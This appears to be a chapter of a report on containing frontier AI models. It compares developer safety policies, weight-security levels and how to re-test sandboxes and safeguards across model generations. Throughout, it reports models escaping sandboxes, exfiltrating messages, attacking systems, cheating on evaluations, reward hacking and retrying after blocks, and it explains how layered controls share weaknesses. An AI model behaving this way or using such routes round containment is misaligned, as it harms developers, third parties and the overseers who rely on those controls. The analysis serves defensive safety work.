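The current rules mostly rely on judgement. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, requires a Risk Report every three to six months, but explicitly does not require one for a new release. Anthropic must do an extra analysis if it publicly releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed, or if it finds that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. In the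 second case, it has 30 days to publish the analysis.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release. It also covers internal agents that substantially advance the frontier, major changes in how OpenAI offers an existing model, and updates that prove unexpectedly capable. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework calls for a risk assessment when the company first releases a model, and another if a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. It extends safety reviews to large-scale internal use once a model reaches certain levels of ability in AI research.

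The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary code that developers can follow to show compliance with the AI Act. Developers who follow it run lighter tests at trigger points they define in advance, such as levels of training compute or stages of development. They do a full assessment before putting a model on the EU market, and update the assessment if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their justification no longer holds. New tools, further training and more compute per answer can all be grounds for an update. For their most capable models, they also update the assessment at least every six months, with some exceptions.

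The Code also requires something close to the formula above. Developers have to include a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation and for improvements after the assessment, and to estimate when they'll have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far. The Code gives no method for calculating the margin or the date.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The developer decides which modifications count as substantial, but its framework must explain how it decides. It must review the framework at least once a year. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

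Two earlier cases are useful for testing these rules: OpenAI's long-running model, which only people inside the company were using, and the hypothetical free scaffold that raises a released model's hacking score.

| Rule | Persistent internal-only model | Better scaffold published after release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Covered if Anthropic finds significantly greater risk; 30 days to publish | No separate trigger; the next Risk Report may be up to six months away |
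| OpenAI, April 2025 | Covered if it substantially advances the frontier | Covers OpenAI's own changes, not an outsider's |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Covered at large scale and certain levels of research ability | Covers new versions of the model |
| EU Code of Practice | Lighter tests during development; the full assessment is tied to the EU market | Covered, if the developer learns of the scaffold |
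| California SB 53 | Summaries to the state about every three months | Covered only if the developer has substantially modified the model |

Anthropic's rule for internal models suits the long-running model better than a rule based on ability alone, because it depends on risk, and persistence can raise risk without raising benchmark scores. But the 30 days start when Anthropic determines that the risk is greater, and the policy sets no deadline for that decision, so the model may have been in use for weeks by then. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) describes an unreleased model, stronger than Mythos 5, that Anthropic staff were already using heavily in August. The August report covered that model and has a section on how Anthropic reviews models before internal use. That review is more useful for containment than the publication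 deadline, because it comes before the model starts work.

The scaffold is an example of a wider weakness, which is that most of the rules are triggered by something the developer does, such as releasing or changing a model. Only the Code clearly treats the loss of a justification as a trigger in itself, and somebody still has to notice the loss. All five rules also concern the risk from a model as a whole, but a model can stay well below every capability threshold and still break one containment assumption, as OpenAI's model did when it kept trying for an hour.

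A register therefore needs its own review triggers. One is the calculated date, and the others should be events that staff can recognise without a meeting, such as the first internal run of a new checkpoint, a larger token budget, a new tool, or any sign that an agent kept trying after it was blocked.

### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026 the two leading developers began arguing about whether the whole industry could use a single number to set its pace. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training and before any reinforcement learning. If a model gives the correct next token an average log-probability of −L, then L is its loss and its perplexity is e^L. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely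 tokens.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's unpublished code, a perplexity of roughly 2.7, and that OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, a perplexity of roughly 2.1. Pachocki, the chief scientist, wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and to cross each one only when their ability to monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a week later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also called for agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up.

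Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but gave three drawbacks of using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises them. Loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. And a cap would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Kaplan's figures compare loss with Anthropic's internal capability index:

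| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored 12 points below o3. Three Claude Sonnet models, versions 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) finds the same pattern over a longer period. OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

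These figures show that loss is not enough by itself. They are weaker evidence against Pachocki's proposal, which already included "other measurements". The proposal also named advances outside pre-training as a challenge, according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* by Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Larsen and colleagues add that a company could deliberately make its perplexity look terrible. For example, a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods under a cap and then use them all at once when it lifted. They still support a limit because they think an incomplete brake is better than none and other brakes could be added. Kaplan's warning about reinforcement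 learning is a prediction about how companies would respond, and nobody has evidence for it yet.

Companies are also hard to compare because each measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes of the curves are comparable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fix this fairly easily with a shared set of test data. Kaplan would track general ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research together. The ability to evade monitoring is the most useful measure for containment because it directly affects whether a control works.

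A developer that reviewed its sandboxes only when loss fell would have skipped the reviews for o1 and o3. It would probably also have skipped the review for the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, whose persistence came from later training. But loss is useful for planning because it is available at the end of pre-training, before anyone has connected the model to tools. It also doesn't depend on prompts or scaffolds, so the elicitation gap hardly affects it. After the long flat stretch, OpenAI's loss dropped sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. A security team that sees a drop like that can book its sandbox tests while the model is still in post-training, but it should book them even if loss stays flat.

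## Reviewing security for model weights and test environments

Setting a date for a security review does not establish what the security team should check. Under a frontier safety framework, the review covers who might attack the developer, what they could reach, and which controls limit their access. A stronger model can make any part of this assessment wrong. The list of attackers is the easiest part to leave unrevised because it seems to be about other people rather than the model.

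### One review in detail

The fullest public example is Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the ASL-3 measures the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. The measures are meant to protect against activist hackers, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and state-backed programmes that attack many targets at once. They don't cover states that specifically target Anthropic, or about ten other groups with state-level resources that can exploit flaws nobody else knows about.

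It also left out sophisticated insiders, meaning staff who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic had widened this exclusion on May 14, 2025, eight days before it activated the protections. The earlier version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the revision minor, but the newly excluded people are the ones best placed to copy the weights.

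Anthropic left out the strongest outside attackers because it assumed the model would not add much to the harm they could already do. That may well have been true of Opus 4, but it is much less plausible for a model that can find unknown flaws without help. Contributors to RAND's work on AI security, writing for the think tank IFP, expect AI models to make attackers with few resources increasingly capable as well, so a group that belonged in a low category last year may not belong there now.

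The review covered the weights because a model costs far more to train than to run. According to RAND (2024), a research organisation whose security levels most frameworks refer to, training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but anyone with a copy of such a model could run it for less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

Anthropic then considered six routes to the weights: employees' devices, suppliers, physical break-ins, cloud services, the widening of limited access, and the final step of moving data out. It added more than 100 controls. For example, an employee who needs access to the weights must give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission is temporary.

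A less common control restricts how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes. At one gigabit per second, a thief could copy them out in about four and a half hours. At 10 megabits per second it would take more than 18 days, which gives the security team much longer to notice. (These speeds are invented, and Anthropic described its own limits as preliminary.)

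### RAND's five levels

RAND's security levels give developers and outsiders a common way to describe how secure a model is. Each level is defined by the attackers it should stop. RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways of getting at the weights, and had the experts rate how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. It then suggested measures for each level, including how many independent layers of security the top three need.

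| Level | Attacks it should usually stop | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | 4 |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | 8 |

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible", and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is only the first version of a standard for it. The experts mostly agreed on what the two lowest levels require but disagreed widely about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously slow down a top state. Specialists would therefore differ widely in how they judge a developer's claim to meet SL4.

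RAND's levels also cover only the theft, copying or imitation of weights, and leave out misuse through a developer's own products. In July 2026, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extended RAND's approach to research secrets. It lists 44 ways they could leak, some as simple as a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The extended framework is still about keeping weights and secrets from outsiders and disloyal staff.

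### How the frameworks tie security to ability

The three leading developers connect security to capability thresholds in different ways.

| Framework | Ability | Security it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 or better |
| | Replacing the rare experts needed for novel weapons | At least ASL-3 for more uses; roughly SL4 recommended for the whole industry |
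| | Automating or dramatically speeding up AI research | Research into much stronger security; roughly SL4 recommended for the whole industry |
| Google, April 2026 | Serious help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | "Level 2+" |
| | Substantially speeding up AI progress | Level 3 |
| | Automating the work of any AI research team at Google | Level 4 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High | Safeguards before release |
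| | Critical | Safeguards during development as well |

Google's entries come from its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the April update of the Google DeepMind policy. Level 2+ adds measures such as background checks and a round-the-clock response team to RAND's SL2, to protect against insiders and well-resourced criminals. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside critique, welcomes this level but criticizes the policy for still relying on internal judgement with little external accountability. Google may accept weaker security if a comparable public model is less well protected.

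Google keeps its recommended security for models with hacking capabilities at Level 2+. It accepts that states might want to steal such a model, but expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage, and thinks higher security would hold back innovation too much. People can dispute how quickly defenders adapt. The argument is reasonable for a stolen model, but it doesn't apply to a model that breaks out of a test.

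OpenAI's entries come from its *Preparedness Framework*, which makes the most useful distinction for containment, between rules that apply at release and rules that apply during development. The developer has until launch day to prepare for the first kind, whereas the second has to work while researchers are still finding out what the model can do. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside reading of the April 2025 version, points out that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical abilities. OpenAI had to settle the details in August 2026, with the model already in use.

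### When the model is already inside

A thief and a capable model threaten a developer in different ways, and controls against the first may do little about the second.

A thief who wants the model weights has to get in, and the first four of the six routes on Anthropic's list are ways of doing so. The controls on laptops, suppliers, offices and internet-facing services are therefore mostly meant to keep people out. An agent in a test environment is already past all of these controls, often with working credentials from the developer.

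Someone stealing model weights also has to move terabytes of data, but a model can do serious harm by sending out a few kilobytes, which is enough for a password or a short program. The limit of 10 megabits per second that held up the copying of the weights for 18 days would let 10 kilobytes out in less than a hundredth of a second. Limits on outbound data help against a model that tries to copy itself, and Google counts this as a benefit of its security measures. But such limits would not have stopped the message that OpenAI's long-running model posted to GitHub.

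RAND's feasibility ratings describe a single operation, and RAND warns that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of operations. Human attackers rarely get many thousands of tries at the same target, but Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs. If one run in 10,000 had led to a breach, there would have been about 14.

The developers knew that guarding against the model itself was a different problem from guarding against a thief. Google concedes in a footnote that RAND's levels were not specifically designed for guarding against the model, and uses them because it has found nothing more useful. Anthropic's July 2026 policy counts AI systems among the insiders whose behaviour the company wants to monitor. OpenAI designed its research sandboxes partly to control a model's outbound connections and to record which run made them. But the reviews gave the model less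 attention than the thief, especially in research clusters, the large groups of machines on which developers train and test their models.

RAND had included the research environment among five places where developers need to protect a model. But OpenAI's research workloads often lacked the safety classifiers and training that its products had. Its monitoring concentrated on internal products and the largest training runs, and did not cover every research run in which a model used tools. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they happened, but for most it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Google's framework requires safeguards against misuse only when a model is released externally. These practices are much harder to defend if the danger is the model rather than a malicious member of the public. The public can't use a research cluster, but the newest model runs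 there first and with the fewest restrictions.

### Opus 4: protection before proof

Anthropic and OpenAI have both tightened security because they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. Tests can miss an ability, so a developer that waits for proof will tend to act late.

The threshold in Anthropic's decision was a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's previous top model, had stayed far enough below this threshold to be released under the older protections, but it had improved on some of the related tasks. Anthropic concluded that a model in the near future might cross the threshold, and started building the stronger protections before it had such a model.

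Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of these tasks, including tests about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers reported that it behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had examined. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model tested at the same time, improved only modestly and did not come near the threshold. The Opus 4 results did not establish that the model was dangerous. Anthropic stated on May 22, 2025 that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, and that it might remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary. It had concluded that the model did not need the next level up.

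Along with the security controls, Anthropic introduced classifiers that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous material, at first only material about biological weapons. It paid outsiders to find ways around the classifiers, monitored public forums and black markets for other methods, and planned to fix each weakness within days or weeks of finding it. Vetted organisations could get exemptions for legitimate work.

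One drawback of acting early is that classifiers also block some harmless requests. Another is that a company may be tempted to stop investigating once the protections are on, and then nobody would know how dangerous the model is. More than a year later, Anthropic's policy still commits it to maintaining or improving ASL-3, so the precaution became permanent. Acting too early was probably less harmful than acting too late, because later models were likely to cross the threshold anyway.

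### Astra: the level that applies during development

OpenAI's decision came with much less warning. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results and some expert assessments. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High.

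A model is Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important real systems and turn them into working attacks. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI confirmed the level on September 1. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious browser flaws made public between June and August. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol while using fewer tokens. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

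The expert-led tests matter most for containment. Astra produced a complete working attack on a hardened browser, escaped its sandbox, and ran commands on the underlying machine. It also combined several flaws it found in a hardened operating system to gain full control. Browser makers have spent years strengthening these sandboxes against skilled human attackers. A developer that relied on similar software to contain its agents would need to stop assuming that the software can do so.

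OpenAI's safeguards were designed to stop people from misusing Astra and to stop Astra from acting without authorisation. The August measures included isolated test environments, tighter limits on networks and tools, stronger encryption of the weights, and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. For release, OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking functions to selected testers and added monitors that can stop a task. It also trained the model to refuse more often. In a test that tried to talk the models into giving prohibited hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

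OpenAI also used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra's much lower propensity to attack is welcome, but it doesn't justify relaxing the sandbox, because a simulated environment may not reproduce the conditions that would lead it to try.

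OpenAI judged the remaining risk low enough for release, based on its own tests of its own model. It needed the other layers because about one request in twelve still got past the model's refusals.

The timing shows a difficulty with any threshold that applies during development. OpenAI had to run Astra to learn that it might be Critical, and it did so in environments it had approved for weaker models. The August 7 announcement paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements, so some such work had been under way. Eleven days later, OpenAI still had to move a significant number of tasks to better-protected systems. Anthropic had its stronger protections ready when Opus 4 came out because it had started preparing them one model earlier. Preparing that early is close to necessary for a level like Critical, because the model has already had a chance to escape by the time the test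 result arrives.

### The hardening of 2026

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. The team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and the company was using so many autonomous agents that its usual access controls no longer suited them.

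Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and brought in researchers from model training. Product teams stopped work on most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. The teams cut the number of people and programs with permanent access to weights or customer data, blocked all outbound traffic from computing clusters by default, made internal services check each other's identity, and retired old shared systems.

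Anthropic says the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. The test environment that had been open since January stayed open throughout. The engineers had strengthened security around Anthropic's most valuable data, which a thief would target, whereas an evaluation environment holds little worth stealing.

After the July discoveries, Anthropic moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger isolation and added a classifier that blocks an escape attempt before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. When it searched recent internal evaluations, it found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox, but it found several misconfigurations that models had used. None had led to a compromise of outside systems. Partners who test models with reduced safeguards must now keep the environment offline by default and verify this before every evaluation.

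The spring work also addressed why a model would break out. Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could win by cheating. To test the effect of such faults, it deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where cheating was possible. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked internal and outside systems to a greater degree than the original model or Anthropic's public models did. Real training mixes are far less flawed, so the experiment shows that these faults can push a model toward such behavior, but not how often that would happen in practice. It suggests that a security review should cover how a model was trained as well as where it runs.

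OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new network controls meant to stop a single compromised workload or supporting service from opening a route, on its own, to the internet or to other internal networks. The company now runs risky code in separate virtual machines, has removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and applies its strictest rules to all work involving Astra or hacking.

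This rule would have mattered in the Hugging Face incident, where the agents got out through the package server. OpenAI had installed that server partly as a precaution, so that sandboxes would not have to contact public software sites directly. A reviewer who asked only whether the sandbox had a direct internet connection would have been correctly told that it did not, but would not have learned about the route through the server.

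### Why layers have to be independent

In December 2025, OpenAI argued for several layers of safeguards against the misuse of hacking abilities, writing that it could not rely on any single category. But several layers offer little more protection than one if the same weakness defeats them all.

Let p be the chance that an attacker gets through any one layer, n the number of layers, and c the chance that a single shared weakness lets the attacker through all of them at once. The chance of a complete failure is then:

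P = c + (1 − c) × pⁿ

If each layer has a 10% chance of failing and the layers share no weaknesses, two layers fail together 1% of the time and four fail 0.01% of the time. With a 2% chance of a shared weakness, two layers fail about 3% of the time, four fail 2.01% and eight fail 2.00%. Going from four layers to eight, as RAND does between SL4 and SL5, would then lower the risk by only about 0.01 percentage points. Halving the chance of a shared weakness would cut the risk nearly in half.

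A more capable model can also weaken several independent layers at once if the same skill defeats them all. Suppose a new model is better at finding software flaws, and its chance of getting through each layer, p, rises from 10% to 50%. Its chance of getting through four layers rises from 0.01% to 6.25%, a 625-fold increase, although the chance for each layer rose only fivefold. Layers of different kinds hold up better, because a model that is excellent at finding software flaws is not necessarily better at hiding its intentions from a monitor or getting a second employee to approve a request.

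Shared weaknesses are often ordinary. For example, many research workloads at OpenAI used the same credential for the package server. OpenAI also found that it had to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries, because a boundary they can change doesn't add a second layer of protection. It now enforces network limits separately at the sandbox and the wider cluster, with firewalls independent of both.

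In Anthropic's incidents, the shared weakness was the belief that the environment was sealed. The prompts stated this as fact, and people saw little need to watch the runs live because they believed it, so one misconfiguration disabled the other layers as well. Anthropic now asks its partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording still applies if the network is misconfigured, so it counts as a second layer, which the old wording did not.

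Every added layer gives attackers more software to probe, as OpenAI's package server did. For SL3, RAND mainly advises exposing less and assuming that attackers have unexpected access or abilities. That assumption also fits an unfamiliar model, so removing a service that agents don't need may improve security more than adding another control around it.

### Questions for each new generation

A reviewer can start from the previous review, but should ask these questions again for each new model:

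- Which attackers did the last review leave out, and is the reason still true? If it was that the model would not help them much, someone needs to test that on the new model.
- What can a process inside the sandbox reach, and what can each of those systems reach in turn? The reviewer should follow every path to its end.
- Who else runs this model? The answer should include contractors, outside testers and staff working with experimental versions.
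- What harm could the model do by sending out only a few kilobytes?
- Which of the product's safeguards are switched off here, and what has replaced each one?
- What single password, administrator, piece of software or belief would defeat two layers at once?
- How many runs will take place, and how many breaches would a one-in-10,000 chance per run produce?
- Did training reward the model for getting around obstacles?
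- If the next test result meant that the team could not rule out a higher threshold, which protections could it switch on that day, and which would take weeks to build?

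## Re-testing safeguards and sandboxes on successive models

A reviewer can answer some questions about a new model from documents, but has to run a test to learn whether a control still works, and the result can be hard to interpret. Suppose the last model escaped from a sandbox in 4 of 200 runs, and the new one escapes in 1 of 200. Someone may have repaired the sandbox, the new model may be less inclined to look for a way out, or the testers may have given it fewer tokens. The difference may also be due to chance. If both models had the same escape rate, five escapes would split at least this unevenly about 37% of the time.

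### Making a fair comparison

When testing a new model, the developer should also retest the previous one instead of copying its score from an old report. Both models should be tested against the same version of the control, with the same tasks, tools, token budget and number of attempts. Scaffolds and testers improve over a year, so if only the new model is tested with the current ones, part of its higher score comes from those improvements.

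Human effort is harder to keep constant. Clymer and colleagues describe how a hypothetical developer would measure it for misuse safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and each member of a red team tries to get the protected model to fulfil them. The developer scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards, then plots the requests fulfilled against the hours spent. This curve is more informative than a pass or a fail because it shows when the safeguards failed. A red team might defeat two sets of safeguards within 40 hours, but get most of the answers in the first hour with one set and only on the last day with the other.

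The red team should be more skilled on average than the novices the developer is worried about, have at least as many resources, and be paid well enough to try hard. If the developer cuts the team's skill, resources or pay when testing the next model, that model's safeguards will look stronger than they are. Account bans during the test would make the results erratic, so the developer measures separately how long a ban delays an attacker and adds that time to the score.

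A team that has already attacked one model will also probably work faster on its successor, which hides part of any improvement in the successor's safeguards. To correct for this, half the team can start with the old model and half with the new one.

Old tests wear out as their answers leak into training data and developers train against similar situations. A developer therefore needs fresh tests beside the old ones, and has to run both models on both sets. In this invented example, the figures are the share of runs in which the model broke a rule:

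| | Old tests | Fresh tests |
|---|---|---|
| Previous model | 30% | 32% |
| New model | 10% | 27% |

On the old tests, the new model broke rules two-thirds less often than the previous model. On the fresh tests, its rate was 27%, only five percentage points lower than the previous model's, so most of the improvement is limited to situations that the developer had already tested. Had the team not run the previous model on the fresh tests, it might have attributed the 27% to harder questions.

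The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers test controls both separately and together. Separate tests show which control has weakened, while combined tests can reveal failures that occur only when the controls work together. A developer that runs only the combined test may get the same score for two model generations even though one control has failed, because another makes up for it.

### Control, ability and inclination

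A lower escape rate can mean that the control got stronger, the model got less able to defeat it, or the model became less likely to try, and each of these explanations needs a separate test.

Testers check whether a control got stronger by keeping the attack the same and changing the control. Anthropic did this with recordings of its 2026 incidents, checking whether its product safeguards would have intervened. One of these, auto mode, reviews an agent's proposed actions before they run. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, possibly because that run closely resembled an ordinary hacking exercise.

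Replaying a recorded attack doesn't show how a model would react to being blocked. When Anthropic restarted the models from the point of a block, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company, while Mythos 5 often tried similar actions to get around the block. A few of these restarts were enough to show that the same control protects better against Opus 4.7 than against Mythos 5.

A test of whether a model can escape a sandbox should tell it to try, because a model that can escape but doesn't try would otherwise score low. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* introduces a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of the isolation software evaluators commonly use. A high score on such a test suggests that the sandbox may not contain the model, even if the model has never tried to escape without being told to.

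To test whether a model is inclined to escape, testers make escape easy, so that a lack of skill doesn't hide a willingness to try. They give the model an ordinary task, leave a way out of the sandbox within easy reach, and see whether the model takes it. A low escape rate in this test doesn't show that the sandbox is secure, because the testers deliberately weakened it.

### How long experts need to defeat safeguards

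AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) contains the clearest published sign of stronger misuse safeguards. AISI's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general way around one model's safeguards against biological misuse. For a model released six months later, they needed more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. Most of that difference is probably due to the safeguards, because the attackers were people, whose skills change slowly.

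AISI's experts still got through the safeguards in seven hours, less than a day's work. Clymer and colleagues count a misuse attempt as serious only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it, and seven extra hours would hardly discourage someone that committed. A novice would need much longer than an expert, but could also copy a method that an expert had published.

These times are for people, and attackers may increasingly have capable models to help them. A developer that relies on a figure like seven hours should repeat the test with red-teamers who can use the best publicly available model, because the safeguard could become easier to defeat even if it hasn't changed.

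### Anthropic's weakened sandboxes

The most striking change between models in their inclination to reach outside a sandbox appeared in a test that Anthropic ran on Mythos 5.2, the successor to Mythos 5.1. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

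The test was probably Siren, which *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) described two weeks later. Siren gives a model a routine task in a sandbox with a known weakness, and places something that would help it finish the task outside the sandbox. Anthropic now runs Siren on new Claude models before release. The test records separately whether a model reaches outside the sandbox and whether it then misbehaves with what it finds. Recent Claude models misbehave far less often than earlier ones, but they still reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases.

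That second result matters more for containment, because a model that reads a file outside the sandbox has already left it. If the 3.1% does come from Siren, it mostly shows that Mythos 5.2 behaves well after leaving the sandbox.

The models were also becoming more capable. Pogorelec reports that in a test on 1,829 published software flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3%, so Mythos 5.2 missed a little over half as many. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results at finding flaws there. A sandbox that neither Opus 5.5 nor Mythos 5.1 had been able to break would now have to contain a model that was about as inclined to misuse a way out and considerably better at finding one.

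### Anthropic's replicated incidents

After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic built simulations of them and ran eight of its models through each one. In the hacking scenario, the model gets an exercise it can solve only by going outside the permitted targets. Another AI model, the auditor, simulates the environment and tries to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic ran the scenario 150 times and counted the runs with at least one severely harmful act, such as faking an identity or breaking into someone else's system.

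In a second scenario, the model gets a task unrelated to hacking, in software engineering, data work or system administration. It can't finish the task without probing or breaking a simulated sandbox boundary, and Anthropic counts the runs in which it tries to cross that boundary.

| Model | Severely harmful act in the hacking exercise | Attempt to cross the sandbox boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
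| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The two columns rank the models differently. Mythos 5 was by far the worst in the hacking exercise, but Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross the boundary more often. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were almost the same in the first scenario and clearly different in the second.

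In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw the model exploit a sandbox flaw to read files beyond its environment. The company rated this as low severity. The case shows that Mythos 5.1 can leave a sandbox, and that its zero reflects the scenario as well as the model.

The 82% for Mythos 5 isn't a forecast either. In AISI's tests, where no auditor was coaxing the model, it took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, a figure that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also gives. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%, and that range should be wider because the runs influenced one another. The two tests also counted different things, but the auditor probably accounts for much of the gap between 21% and 82%. Anthropic warns that its rates are likely higher than a fixed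 environment would produce, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often any of them would do harm.

In the third scenario, a simplified copy of the Hugging Face incident, all eight models got a perfect score of zero. A test that can't detect attacks would give the same result, so Anthropic included a ninth model, a version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to cheat for rewards. That model attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, so the scenario can detect the behaviour.

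Anthropic also replayed moments from its real incidents with different models. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its harmful plan, Opus 5 declined to continue in every replay. At the equivalent point in the research model's incident, Opus 5 almost never declined. Mythos 5.1 was more consistent, declining about 75% to 85% of the time in each of the three incidents it faced. One drawback of the method is that each model continues from actions that another model chose. Still, a developer that had replayed only the first incident would have thought Opus 5 was completely safe.

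### Cheating rates across companies

Tests of cheating roughly measure how inclined a model is to push against a control. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going outside the scope of a task or breaking its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut, which includes attacking the machine the model is running on. AISI used an AI monitor to read the records of its hacking tests and found that every model it checked had tried to cheat. The monitor misses some cases, so the measured rates of cheating are minimums.

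The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates from 475 runs of each model. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. Each rate is uncertain by about three percentage points in either direction, so there is no detectable change across the three OpenAI models. Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% of runs. AISI found no clear trend with capability across developers and concluded that training methods substantially affect cheating.

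GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in another test. The news site Forkast reports that METR detected cheating in it more often than in any public model METR had evaluated before, while AISI's figures put it between its two predecessors. METR used different tasks and its own definition of cheating, which may fully explain the difference, but a buyer who read only one of the results would get a quite different idea of how the model compares with older ones than a buyer who read only the other.

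### How many clean runs are enough

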